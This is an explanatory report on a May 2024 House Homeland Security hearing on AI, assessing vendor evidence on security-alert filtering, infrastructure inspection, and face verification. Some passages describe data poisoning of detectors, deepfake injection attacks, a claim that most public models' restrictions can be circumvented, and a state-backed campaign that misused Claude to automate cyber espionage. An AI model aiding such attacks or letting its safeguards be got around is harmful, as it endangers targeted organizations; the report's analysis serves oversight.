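# The House Homeland Security Committee's May 2024 hearing on artificial intelligence for homeland defense

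## The hearing, its witnesses and the two opening statements

On May 22, 2024, the US House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on how artificial intelligence could help protect the country. Three company executives and one civil liberties advocate testified about the work of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which is responsible for borders, aviation security, civilian cybersecurity and disaster response, and about the tools private companies could supply for that work. The official printed record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025), contains the spoken testimony, the longer written statements and the answers witnesses sent in afterwards.

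The committee drafts legislation on homeland security and oversees DHS. At a hearing, its members collect testimony but do not vote on bills, and nothing a witness or member says binds an agency. The hearing produces a public record that members can use later when they write a bill or press the department for answers. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, said at the outset that no single committee could handle AI.

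Green swore in the witnesses and gave each of them five minutes to summarize a written statement. Each member then had five minutes for questions and answers. The oath exposed witnesses to prosecution for deliberate lies, but nobody at the hearing was responsible for checking claims such as sales figures. Twenty-two members attended, eleven from each party. The session ran until 12:53 p.m., almost an hour past the noon finish listed on the House Committee on Homeland Security's event page, *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2024). Members who ran out of time could submit questions for the record, which are written questions whose answers the committee prints with the transcript. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, said he had many to submit, but the printed appendix contains only Green's questions.

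### The setting in May 2024

Much of Washington's interest in AI dated from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the committee had started earlier. Thompson (2023), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)*, recalled hearings in the two previous Congresses on how AI and quantum computing would affect cybersecurity. Thompson, of Mississippi, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the committee.

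The main federal AI policy at the time of the hearing was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. President Trump had revoked it by the time a January 2025 order appeared in the Federal Register (2025). Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight principles. AI was to be safe and secure, which meant testing systems before use and monitoring them afterwards. The government was to promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, guard privacy and civil liberties, manage the risks of its own AI use, and lead internationally.

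DHS had a long list of tasks under the order. Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, went through them in a written statement for the hearing:

- DHS was to set up an AI Safety and Security Board of public and private experts.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, was to work with other agencies on an AI risk assessment for each infrastructure sector.
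- DHS was to run a pilot in which AI would find and fix vulnerabilities on federal networks.
- DHS was to update its security guidance to take in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- It also had work on immigration routes for AI experts and on the theft of AI intellectual property.

Two AI roadmaps followed, one for CISA and one for the whole department. CISA published its roadmap on November 14, 2023, and announced it in *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The roadmap covered the agency's own use of AI, the security of AI systems, malicious uses of AI against infrastructure, cooperation with partners, and hiring. DHS released the department-wide roadmap in 2024, shortly before the hearing. In it, DHS committed to AI that was rigorously tested,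 protected privacy and civil rights, and was transparent and explainable. DHS also warned that false data fed to a critical sensor could cause service disruptions or shutdowns.

Green presented the May session as a follow-up to the cybersecurity subcommittee's session of December 12, 2023. The record of that earlier session, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), focuses more narrowly on how to secure AI itself and what CISA should do under the Biden order. All four witnesses in December came from industry. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, called the order a first step in building security into the technology and said its effectiveness would depend on implementation. He argued that AI was at its core software, so CISA should fit it into existing programs rather than create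 new ones.

In December 2023, Ian Swanson, head of the security company Protect AI, said that businesses and agencies likely could not give the committee a complete inventory of the AI they used. Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM Consulting also pressed for an inventory, so that CISA would know where AI was running and where the risks were (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Five months later, a witness at the May hearing wrote that the public still had no broad list of the AI technologies used for national security.

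### The four witnesses

Troy Demmer co-founded Gecko Robotics, a Pittsburgh company whose wall-climbing robots inspect boilers, pipelines, ship hulls and missile silos. He traced the company to 2013, when a power plant near his college kept shutting down because its managers had almost no data on failing equipment. The US Navy and Air Force were customers. He mainly argued that AI for infrastructure needs far better inspection data, which was also an argument for buying what Gecko sells. Among other requests, he asked DHS to loosen the entry limits of its Silicon Valley Innovation Program, which funds start-ups to develop technology for the department. By his account, the program took companies with fewer than 200 full-time staff, and Gecko had more than 250.

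Michael Sikorski was chief technology officer of Unit 42, the threat intelligence and incident response division of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. He had worked at the National Security Agency and the security firm Mandiant, taught at Columbia University, and led the team that analyzed the back door used in the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in widely used network software. His employer had more than 30 products that used AI, sold to the federal government, and had launched a new AI security line the month of the hearing. Sikorski urged the government to use its purchasing power to spread AI-based cyber defense, and his figures on how well such products work came from the company's own operations and customers.

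Ajay Amlani ran the Americas business of iProov, which sells face verification, a one-to-one check of whether a person is who they claim to be. He had advised Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, and later worked at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. iProov had gone through every phase of the Silicon Valley Innovation Program, and Amlani asked Congress to expand it.

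Jake Laperruque was deputy head of security and surveillance work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that defends civil rights and civil liberties in digital matters. He had earlier worked on surveillance at the Project on Government Oversight and clerked for a Senate subcommittee on privacy. Jackson Lee's statement labels him the "Democratic Witness". By custom, the majority chooses most of a panel and the minority invites one person. His organization had long sought legal limits on police use of face recognition, and he wanted Congress to create an oversight board for AI in national security.

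Most of the evidence for AI's benefits came from executives who would gain if DHS bought more of it. That interest does not make their claims false, and vendors often hold the only data on how their products perform. But the only witness without that interest specialized in rights and surveillance and could not check a figure on malware or corrosion.

No DHS official testified. The absence was deliberate, since Green had described the purpose as hearing from "private-sector stakeholders", but it meant that no witness could speak for the department when members asked about its systems. When Michael Guest, a Mississippi Republican, asked how AI could help identify people crossing the southwest border, Amlani replied that iProov could not speak for DHS and instead recalled a fingerprint program at airports in 2003.

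### Green's opening statement

A few days before the hearing, Green said in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2024) that he wanted to examine how AI could fill workforce gaps, strengthen cyber defense and spur innovation that Americans could trust. In his opening statement, he called homeland defense one of the most promising areas for expanding the use of AI.

Green began with AI at DHS, where some systems were in use and others were still under study. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), he said, had used AI with drones and cameras to spot unauthorized crossings in real time. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using it to find patterns of trafficking and smuggling in large data sets. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was still examining AI for X-ray images of carry-on bags, and "may soon look to" face recognition to pick out security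 threats among travelers. CISA was weighing both the risks and the uses of AI. Green gave no results for any of these systems.

The chairman's strongest reservation was about face recognition at airports. He said the systems capture and store images of Americans and foreign travelers, which raised substantial privacy concerns, and he wanted TSA's use of them balanced with strong protections for privacy and civil liberties. This was a concession from someone who favored wider adoption, and it raised the dispute over face recognition before any witness had spoken.

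Green then gave two reasons for urgency. First, China had made AI a national priority and was investing heavily in research, talent and infrastructure, and he thought threats would be harder to counter if adversaries led the field. Second, he quoted DHS's 2024 threat assessment, according to which malicious actors had begun testing AI-developed malware and AI-assisted programming. These could make attacks on pipelines, railways and other infrastructure larger, faster and harder to detect. The transcript has "more invasive" attacks where Green's prepared text has "more evasive". The prepared version is almost certainly right, since Laperruque quoted nearly the same phrase, with "evasive", from the DHS roadmap. In either wording, DHS was describing experiments and their possible consequences, not a wave of AI-made attacks.

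Green spoke briefly about regulation, saying Congress should treat AI with "appropriate nuance" so that members understood what proposed rules would do to American businesses. About half an hour later, Laperruque used the phrase to make a different argument, citing Green in support of the view that AI makes people safer only when agencies use it responsibly.

### Thompson's opening statement

One of the three principles in Thompson's statement was that AI models and their training data must not reinforce existing biases. He wanted the government to develop its AI under policies written to eliminate bias, test it repeatedly, and recruit people from varied backgrounds who could notice bias before it entered a model.

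The second principle required the government to examine how each use of AI affects civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, and to review uses by law enforcement and national security agencies especially closely. Thompson added that DHS employees should have a say in how the department deploys AI, because they know best where the gaps are. Thompson (2024), in *Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)*, called AI a tool for the workforce that should never replace people.

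The remaining principle was security. Thompson thought that existing cybersecurity practice would apply to AI in many respects, and he commended CISA for promoting secure by design, which means building security into a product from the start. Garbarino had taken a similar position in December.

Thompson praised Biden's order for putting the government on a path consistent with these principles. Civil rights, privacy, workers and security all appear among the order's eight principles too. Thompson went further on jobs, ruling out any replacement of workers. Biden had written that AI should not cause harmful disruption to the labor force, which leaves room for some replacement.

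He warned that China, Russia and Iran had spent four years improving their ability to influence American voters and undermine confidence in election results, and that AI would make that easier. He wanted more effort to identify manipulated content and to help the public recognize foreign influence operations.

### Where the two statements differed

Green and Thompson both wanted DHS to use AI, asked for privacy safeguards, and expected foreign governments to exploit the technology. Neither proposed banning any use. Their views on labor did not fully conflict, since an agency can use AI to cover vacant posts, as Green hoped, without dismissing anyone. They would disagree over what to do when AI can do the work of a filled post, which only Thompson addressed.

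The two opening statements differ most clearly in what they left out. Green did not mention bias, elections or the Biden order, although Garbarino, a fellow Republican, had spoken of the order with some approval five months before. Thompson did not mention the border or the cost of regulation to companies. He also did not mention face recognition by name, so Green was more specific about the most contested technology of the day. Both men mentioned China. Green described it chiefly as a rival developer and so a reason to move fast. Thompson named it as a government that manipulates voters, and his remedy was better detection of false content.

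Green and Thompson also differed on who should bear the burden of proof. Green asked Congress to understand how rules would affect business before imposing them, while Thompson asked agencies to show that a system would not harm people's rights before deploying it. Neither said what evidence would be enough, such as what error rate would be acceptable or who should measure it.

The majority's summary two days later followed Green's priorities. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024) quotes questions only from Republican members, on subjects such as cyber defense, the cyber workforce and drones. It includes Laperruque's remarks on human review of AI results but does not mention bias or face recognition, the only technology on which Green himself had raised a privacy concern.

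### Five minutes at a time

Members of both parties found the format too tight. Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat, suggested that the committee might need more hearings because the time went so quickly. He then overran his five minutes with a question about whether technology companies did enough to guard against espionage by employees from hostile states.

Green agreed that five minutes in a hearing room "just aren't getting it". He proposed a "town hall-type thing" in which members would question experts at length. It might start with presentations on subjects such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from, so that members would understand enough to ask better questions. He asked Ivey to work with him on it but set no date. Thomas Suozzi, a New York Democrat, later said he was very interested in some sort of offsite retreat.

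The Washington Times (2024) compared the idea with the recent "insight forums" of Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, where senators could question figures such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates without the usual time limits. Those forums were held behind closed doors, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, derided them as a "giant cocktail party" for large technology companies. A longer format would have helped with the problem that Ivey raised, but holding it in private would have left the public without a printed record. Green did not say whether his version would be open.

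Later in the session Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, gave his five minutes to Green. Green spent most of them on public trust and face recognition, then asked Sikorski how serious a threat data poisoning was to military systems that make very quick decisions. He offered to move the discussion elsewhere if necessary. Before the time ran out, Sikorski said that it was a concern and that developers should protect their models and training data.

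## Company figures on cyber defense and infrastructure inspection

Sikorski began his case for AI in cyber defense with the SolarWinds attack, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security record. He had helped several companies respond to the attack. Their tools, he said, had flagged both the malware arriving on a machine and the intruders moving from there to other machines, but analysts missed these warnings among all the others. He offered company figures as evidence that AI can fix this problem.

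### How an AI-assisted security operations center works

A security operations center is the team and tools an organization uses to watch its networks and respond to attacks. It works from logs, where computers, firewalls and online services record each login, file transfer and connection as an event. Detection software checks these events against known signs of attack and normal behavior, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and very few are real break-ins.

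AI can help to sort these alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed the research and divided the sorting into four jobs:

- Filtering removes alerts that are almost certainly harmless before an analyst sees them.
- Ranking puts the rest in order, using such things as the importance of the machine and the user's recent behavior.
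- Grouping joins related alerts into one incident. A suspicious email, an odd login and a large upload may each look unremarkable, but together they can reveal a theft.
- Language models summarize the incident and answer an analyst's questions. Sikorski called such assistants "copilots".

Filtering carries the most risk because analysts never see the alerts it removes. A designer can meet any target for reducing the workload by discarding more alerts. Designers therefore try to discard as many as possible while keeping the miss rate, the share of real attacks that the filter suppresses, under a fixed limit. Ndichu and colleagues put the typical limit in working systems at 2 percent.

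Real attacks are also rare. At one large center covered by the survey, only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. A classifier that caught that alert and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other 9,999 would be right 99 percent of the time, but it would still give analysts about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

### Palo Alto Networks' figures

Palo Alto Networks took in an average of 59 billion events a day on its own networks. Its system reduced them to 26,000 alerts, and then to 75 that needed further analysis.

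Most events on a network are routine, so any center has to ignore nearly all of them. The cut from 26,000 alerts to 75 matters more, but Sikorski did not say how many of the 25,925 dropped alerts were real attacks or how many of the remaining 75 were false alarms. The committee could not have assumed a standard false-alarm rate, since *CORTEX* (2025) cites industry estimates of 40 to 45 percent and academic findings close to 99 percent.

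If one alert in 10,000 were real, as at the center in the survey, the company would face two or three real attacks a day. The published counts would be the same whether the list of 75 contained all of those attacks or none. If the system missed 2 percent of real attacks, it would miss one about every 19 days. The true rates at Palo Alto Networks may be quite different, but without them nobody can tell whether the system filters alerts safely.

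The company said that, across all its customers, it detected 2.3 million new attacks and blocked 11.3 billion attacks in total each day. Sikorski did not define an attack, which could mean a whole break-in or a single malicious email, file or probe.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said he had just met with one of the country's largest technology companies, which reported about 150,000 attacks a day. Palo Alto Networks' total works out to about 174,000 blocked attacks a day for each of its 65,000 customers. Its average customer probably does not attract more attacks than a technology giant, so the two companies probably define an attack differently.

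Sikorski wrote that customers who adopted the AI-driven center cut their mean time to respond, the average time a team takes to contain an incident, from two or three days to under two hours. They also closed incidents at five times the earlier rate and analyzed four times as much data each day. In almost half of incident response cases, he wrote, attackers now took data out in under a day, before a team that needs two days to respond could stop them. A few years earlier, attackers had needed more than a week.

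However, an average can fall without any change in how a team handles serious attacks. If one incident takes 60 hours and software closes 39 trivial ones almost instantly, the mean is about an hour and a half. Sikorski did not say how many customers the figures covered or how the company chose them. He also gave no comparison group, so readers cannot separate the product's effect from that of new staff or other changes made at the same time.

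Teams also measure response time differently. Sikorski's written statement describes it as the time to contain an incident, but some teams measure until they close the file, which may be much later. He suggested to Glenn Ivey that response times could go into a kind of report card for critical infrastructure. Everyone would need to use the same definition for such a report card.

A large improvement is still plausible because much of a two-day response may be time spent in a queue. Software that sorts the queue can shorten the wait even if analysts work no faster.

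### Studies with a comparison group

Microsoft researchers soon published a more careful test of a similar product. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organizations that used Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not. It used records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024 to measure how resolution times changed in each group after the first group adopted the tool.

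By the third month, adopters' resolution times had fallen 30 percent relative to the other group, so they resolved incidents about 1.4 times as fast. The first two months showed no clear effect, and the third-month result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0487). Bono and colleagues did not claim that Copilot caused the gain, since an organization with a bigger budget might buy the tool and hire analysts in the same month. Their main analysis left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which excludes the long delays in Sikorski's baseline. When they raised the limit to two days, the estimated reduction was 32 percent.

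The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry nonprofit, avoided the budget problem by randomly assigning 148 participants to investigate two security alerts with or without an AI tool. It ran the trial with Dropzone AI, which makes the tool. The AI group finished 45 percent faster on one alert and 61 percent faster on the other, and was 22 and 29 percent more accurate. Even if "61 percent faster" means 61 percent less time, the speedup on that alert was a factor of about 2.6.

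The trial in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) used simulated scenarios, according to its publication page. Participants started from alerts that someone had already selected for investigation. The trial is good evidence that AI can help a person examine an alert, but it did not test whether AI would select the right alerts to investigate.

Research on that earlier step gives Sikorski some support. DeepCASE, a system in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, reduced analysts' workload by about 90 percent in a test that included real company data, with a reported rate of underestimated risk below 0.001 percent. Palo Alto Networks' second cut is considerably more aggressive, removing 99.7 percent of alerts.

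Evidence of this kind is scarce. Only nine of the survey's 87 core studies used real operational data or a working deployment, and four of those nine were the survey team's own. Ndichu and colleagues also found that models trained in one center consistently fail to carry over to others, so a result from Palo Alto Networks' own network is a weak guide to what DHS would get. Few of the studies tested the filter against attackers who disguise their activity as harmless.

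By October 2026, AI agents could take on more of an analyst's job. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a benchmark in which an agent starts from one alert and searches a live log system for evidence before deciding whether the alert is real. The paper compares five approaches and describes the work as a first step toward a comprehensive study.

### Gecko's inspection data

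Troy Demmer also cited data volumes, but he argued that infrastructure owners have too little data. He said that manual inspection of one asset for an unnamed national security customer produced 3,000 readings, while Gecko's robots collected more than 8 million on the same asset.

Inspectors working by hand usually hold a gauge against a surface and measure one spot at a time, often while hanging from ropes. Corrosion is uneven and can eat a pit into a steel wall while the metal nearby stays sound, so a few widely spaced readings can easily miss the pit.

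How much the robot's extra readings help depends on the size of the dangerous defects, which Demmer did not give. If a thinned patch covers a fraction *p* of the surface and an inspector takes *n* readings at random places, the chance that every reading misses the patch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the patch covers one ten-thousandth of the surface, 3,000 readings miss it 74 percent of the time, while 8 million are practically certain to hit it. But when it covers one thousandth, 3,000 readings find it 95 percent of the time.

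Taking a reading of a patch is also useful only if the sensor measures it correctly. A badly calibrated sensor repeats the same error across a million readings. Demmer made a similar point when he said that AI needs data people can audit and question.

Predicting failure is harder than finding thin metal. One scan shows how thick a wall is today, but an engineer needs at least two scans, taken some time apart, to estimate how fast the wall is thinning. A model that forecasts breakdowns must also be trained on data from many assets, including some that failed, so eight million readings from one asset are not enough.

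Demmer gave no count of failures avoided and did not compare Gecko's forecasts with those of ordinary inspectors. He mentioned the collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, a few miles from Gecko's headquarters, but did not show that more readings would have prevented it. In a written answer, Gecko said it lacked a deep understanding of the AI capabilities the government wanted for bridges, tunnels and power plants, and would like to work with the government on them.

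Gecko had hired former manual inspectors and trained them to operate its robots, so some people who once hung from ropes at dangerous heights no longer had to.

### What AI gives attackers

Sikorski's clearest example of attackers using AI was phishing, in which a message tricks someone into clicking a link or giving up a password. Bad grammar used to give many of these messages away. AI can write them without mistakes and, if an attacker has access to someone's inbox, imitate how that person writes. Sikorski wrote that click-through rates were skyrocketing as a result, but gave no figures.

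In his spoken testimony, he was more cautious about other uses. He said attackers were "poking around" with AI to survey networks for weaknesses and starting to explore how it could produce malware variants that look different each time. He went further in his written statement, saying that attackers could now run many attacks on one company at once. He didn't give a count of cases in either.

Ajay Amlani said attackers "no longer have to be sophisticated" because AI gives beginners advanced tools. Sikorski described another reason that skill mattered less. In the ransomware business, one group breaks into a network and sells the access to another, which extorts the victim. When Crane asked why attacks had risen so sharply, Sikorski pointed to this division of labor and did not mention AI, so a rise in attacks is poor evidence of what AI has done.

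### Data poisoning and secure AI by design

AI systems can also be targets. An attacker might use data poisoning to teach a malware detector to treat a certain kind of malicious file as safe. Sikorski told Green that an attacker who can do this may not need to attack the technology at all. Jake Laperruque warned in writing that the dangerous outputs of a tampered system might not be obvious. He was worried about systems that distribute electricity as well as those built for security.

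Alert filters have a similar weakness if they learn from analysts' past decisions. Ndichu and colleagues warn that such feedback could create blind spots that an attacker controls. Tired analysts may also mislabel alerts, and a model trained on their decisions can learn the same mistakes.

Sikorski's remedy was "secure AI by design", which applies the secure-by-design principle to AI products. It had three parts in his written statement:

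1. Developers secure each step of building an AI application, including the outside code and models they bring in.
2. Organizations protect the application, its model and its data while it runs.
3. Employers oversee how their staff use AI.

He thought the internet showed the harm in leaving security until later, and told Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, that companies racing to release AI products cut corners. He said that half of employees used AI applications without permission and that users could get around the built-in restrictions of 80 percent of public models. He did not name the research behind either number.

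The three parts are sensible, but they include no standard for how secure a system must be. Green asked in writing how to judge whether a model was "good enough" for national security. Sikorski recommended continually finding and reducing a system's risks but gave no threshold.

The committee later took up a related concern about outside models. In April 2026, Andrew Garbarino, by then its chairman, and the head of the House China committee opened a joint investigation into the risks of adopting AI models developed in China (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

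### Attackers, defenders and the later evidence

Thanedar asked the panel how likely an AI-driven attack on the scale of NotPetya or WannaCry was in the next five years. Both were 2017 malware outbreaks that spread from computer to computer and disrupted organizations worldwide. No witness gave a probability. Sikorski called such an attack a "huge concern" and said Russia could have exploited far more of the networks opened by the SolarWinds attack if AI had done the work of its "human army". Laperruque said AI could be either the weapon or the target.

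Sikorski was more hopeful when speaking with Crane, saying that defenders could use AI to remove software flaws before attackers used AI to find them. Green later asked him in writing whether generative AI would help attackers or defenders more. Sikorski replied that both were using it and that the benefits for defense were very encouraging. He then repeated the company's figures on new attacks and response times, but those figures describe only the defenders' side.

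About 18 months after the hearing, attackers used the kind of automation he had imagined for SolarWinds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that misused the company's AI model, Claude, and that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work, from reconnaissance to gathering data for theft, and targeted about 30 organizations. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they broke into a small number of those organizations.

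The case confirms much of what Sikorski feared about speed and labor. It gives less support to Amlani's claim about beginners, since the attackers had state backing. It was also a targeted spying operation, which is quite different from the runaway damage Thanedar asked about. The five-year period in his question ends in May 2029.

Evidence that AI can find software flaws has also grown quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic executives gave committee members a live demonstration of Mythos, a model known for its advanced hacking abilities. The demonstration showed members how AI identifies software flaws and reasons through them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Sikorski hoped defenders would use this ability, but it is just as useful to attackers.

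The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee took up AI security again on June 4, 2026. The witnesses included Google's head of threat intelligence and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing*, Pillsbury reported that AI was giving defenders new tools to find, rank and fix flaws, but was also letting attackers search for flaws, exploit them and develop malware on a larger scale. In 2024, Sikorski had described attackers as only starting to use AI in some of these ways.

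Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends partly on how fast people repair the flaws it finds. Defenders have to test and install a fix on every affected machine, and a single unrepaired flaw may be enough for an attacker. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's summary, the witnesses in June 2026 told members that state and local bodies needed better basic security to get the most from AI defenses. Sikorski had also raised basic security in 2024, when he praised CISA's scanning services and said the country lacked a good measure of how well organizations protect themselves.

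## Tests and case reports on face recognition and screening

The testimony on face recognition drew on laboratory tests and reports of individual cases. Ajay Amlani supported the technology and Jake Laperruque warned about it, but they were mostly discussing different uses. Amlani told Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, that biometric verification is "very different" from biometric recognition, but Carter's time ran out before Amlani could explain why.

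### How a computer compares faces

Face verification is a one-to-one check, as when software compares a traveler's live face with their passport photo. Face identification is a one-to-many search, as when a police officer uses software to look for the face in a stranger's photo in a database of perhaps millions.

Both use the same basic comparison, which Grother, who tests face recognition at NIST, sets out in a series of slides:

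1. Software finds the face in each photo and aligns it.
2. A neural network turns each face into a template, which is a list of numbers describing its features.
3. Software compares the two templates and calculates a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match.

The system's owner chooses the threshold. Two photos of the same person never produce quite the same template, because light, angle and age differ. Some strangers also look alike. A higher threshold reduces false matches, where the system takes two people for one, but increases missed matches, where it fails to recognize someone it should. A bank might accept more missed matches, since an honest customer can try again. A border agency looking for a known terrorist might lower the threshold and accept more false matches.

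False matches add up in a search because the system compares the new photo with every photo it searches. If the probability of falsely matching two strangers' photos is *f*, a search of *N* strangers' photos returns *Nf* false matches on average. If *f* is one in a million, a passport check almost never confuses two strangers, but a search of ten million photos returns about ten wrong people.

Wanted people are also rare. Suppose one million travelers pass an airport camera, ten of them are on a wanted list, and the system recognizes 99 percent of wanted people. It will probably identify all ten. If it also raises a false alert for one in 1,000 innocent travelers, officers get about 1,000 false alerts along with the ten true ones. If the rate is one in 100,000, they get about ten false alerts.

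Green had said that TSA might soon use face recognition to find security threats among travelers, which would require this kind of search. In May 2024, TSA was already using the simpler check at some airports, comparing a traveler's face with the photo on an ID.

The same arithmetic applies to one of Laperruque's examples. To illustrate a badly programmed system, he cited a 2019 newspaper report that face recognition had wrongly flagged members of the public 96 percent of the time, or 24 false alerts for each true one. In the imaginary airport, a system would produce that result if it wrongly flagged only about one innocent traveler in 4,000. The 96 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of bad programming. Laperruque's practical worry still holds, since officers who see that many false alerts may stop taking alerts seriously.

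### Laperruque's evidence on errors

*Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024) cited a NIST study in which some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published the study in December 2019, after running 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos. The gaps varied widely between algorithms, and those of up to 100 times came from one-to-one comparisons, so the finding is relevant to products like Amlani's as well as to police searches.

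How often errors happen depends on the baseline rate as well as the ratio. If the lower error rate is one in ten million, a rate a hundred times higher is one in 100,000, which might be tolerable at a passport gate, but if the lower rate is one in 10,000, the higher one is one in 100, which would not be. The study was also more than four years old at the time of the hearing. Laperruque wrote that some vendors claimed to have overcome the problem, but that it remained huge for other systems, mainly because developers had trained them on unrepresentative sets of faces.

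To settle the matter for a particular product, an agency must test it at the threshold the agency will use. Laperruque asked for such tests, run by independent experts in real conditions. Amlani also favored more testing, and iProov wrote that vendors compete vigorously for the top places in NIST's tables.

Laperruque's other main evidence was press reports, from 2020 to January 2024, about people whom police had wrongly arrested or jailed after a false match. Some lost their jobs or faced enormous legal bills. The reports show that these harms happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many errors went undetected. Laperruque thought there were probably many more cases, since police often do not reveal that they used face recognition.

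Several of his examples concern how police use the software. In New York, detectives thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photo of Harrelson instead of the suspect's. The city's police also edited photos before searching, replacing closed eyes with generic ones or mirroring half a face to fill in the missing half, so the software searched for a partly invented face.

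The FBI set its system to return between two and 50 candidates for every search, with a default of 20, according to a 2019 privacy assessment that Laperruque cites. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is the wrong person. An officer may still pick the closest one, because people tend to trust automated results even when other evidence contradicts them. Marketing can make this worse. Clearview AI, whose face search CBP and ICE had used, told customers they would almost never get a false positive.

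A customer using iProov's product avoids most of these problems because they want the system to work, hold the phone close, and need to match only one photo. Bias is still possible. Amlani told Carter that iProov trained its software on representative data from many countries, but he gave no error rates for different groups.

Green later asked Amlani how reliable face recognition was, adding that a company in his district scanned the blood vessels in the hand and claimed it had never failed. Amlani said that passwords were weak and that people were comfortable unlocking their phones by face, but he gave no error rate. He recommended "facial matching and facial recognition and facial verification" together, which blurred the distinction he had drawn for Carter.

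### iProov's laboratory tests

A verification system can compare faces perfectly and still let in an impostor who shows it a mask or a video. iProov tries to prevent this with liveness detection, a check that a real person is present. Amlani described the method to Daniel Goldman, a New York Democrat. The user's phone or computer screen shines light on the face. Software analyzes how the skin reflects the light, calculates the face's three-dimensional shape and checks the skin's translucency. It compares the face with the reference photo at the same time.

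Projecting colors onto the face in a random order helps against videos made in advance, because a forger who does not know the order has to generate the right reflections on the spot. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that wants to reduce the use of passwords, mentions this technique in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024).

iProov gave the committee its strongest figure in a written answer to Green. Ingenium Biometrics, a laboratory the FIDO Alliance had accredited, had run "no less than 10,000 tests", and no attack had passed. iProov (2024) announced the result in the same words on June 6, two weeks after the hearing.

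Most readers would take this to mean 10,000 attacks. However, the FIDO Alliance gives 10,000 as the minimum number of tests in the whole program, which also measures accuracy and usability. The certificate that the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued in July lists three results, shown here with the limits in its rulebook:

| Measure | iProov's result | Limit for this level |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers wrongly accepted | 0.021% | 1% |
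| Genuine users wrongly rejected | 0.14% | 7% |
| Attacks accepted | 0.00% | 7% for each attack type, 4% overall |

The first row covers strangers who present their own faces. A rate of 0.021 percent is about one in 4,800, so the laboratory must have made several thousand such comparisons. If they count toward the 10,000, they could account for much of that total.

Neither the certificate nor the entry in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* gives the number of attacks. The rules require 15 test subjects and 14 types of attack, which makes 210 combinations. If the laboratory tried each combination ten times, for example, it would have made 2,100 attacks.

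The number of attacks matters because a system can stop all of them by luck. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Zero successes in 10,000 attacks would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a true success rate above about 0.03 percent. With 2,100 attacks the limit is about 0.14 percent, and with 210 it is about 1.4 percent.

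Even these limits are somewhat optimistic. Ten tries with the same mask are not independent, because a mask that fails once will probably fail again. The calculation also covers only the attack types that the laboratory tried.

The tests left out an important type of attack, injection, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a deepfake straight into the data stream. Under the 2024 rules, a vendor documented its protections against injection and the laboratory checked the documents without attacking the product. iProov told Green that there was no globally accepted standard for detecting injection attacks. The perfect score was evidence of protection against masks and replayed videos, but little evidence of protection against the deepfakes that Amlani had stressed at the hearing.

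Ingenium later filled much of this gap. It spent 40 days trying to find an injection method that worked against iProov's product and found none, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The product wrongly rejected 1.3 percent of genuine users in that evaluation, about nine times the rate on the earlier certificate, although the two tests may not measure quite the same thing.

The FIDO Alliance's rules include an optional test for bias by age, gender and skin tone, but it counts only genuine users whom the system rejects. It omits false matches, which let the wrong person in, although the 2019 NIST study found its largest demographic differences there.

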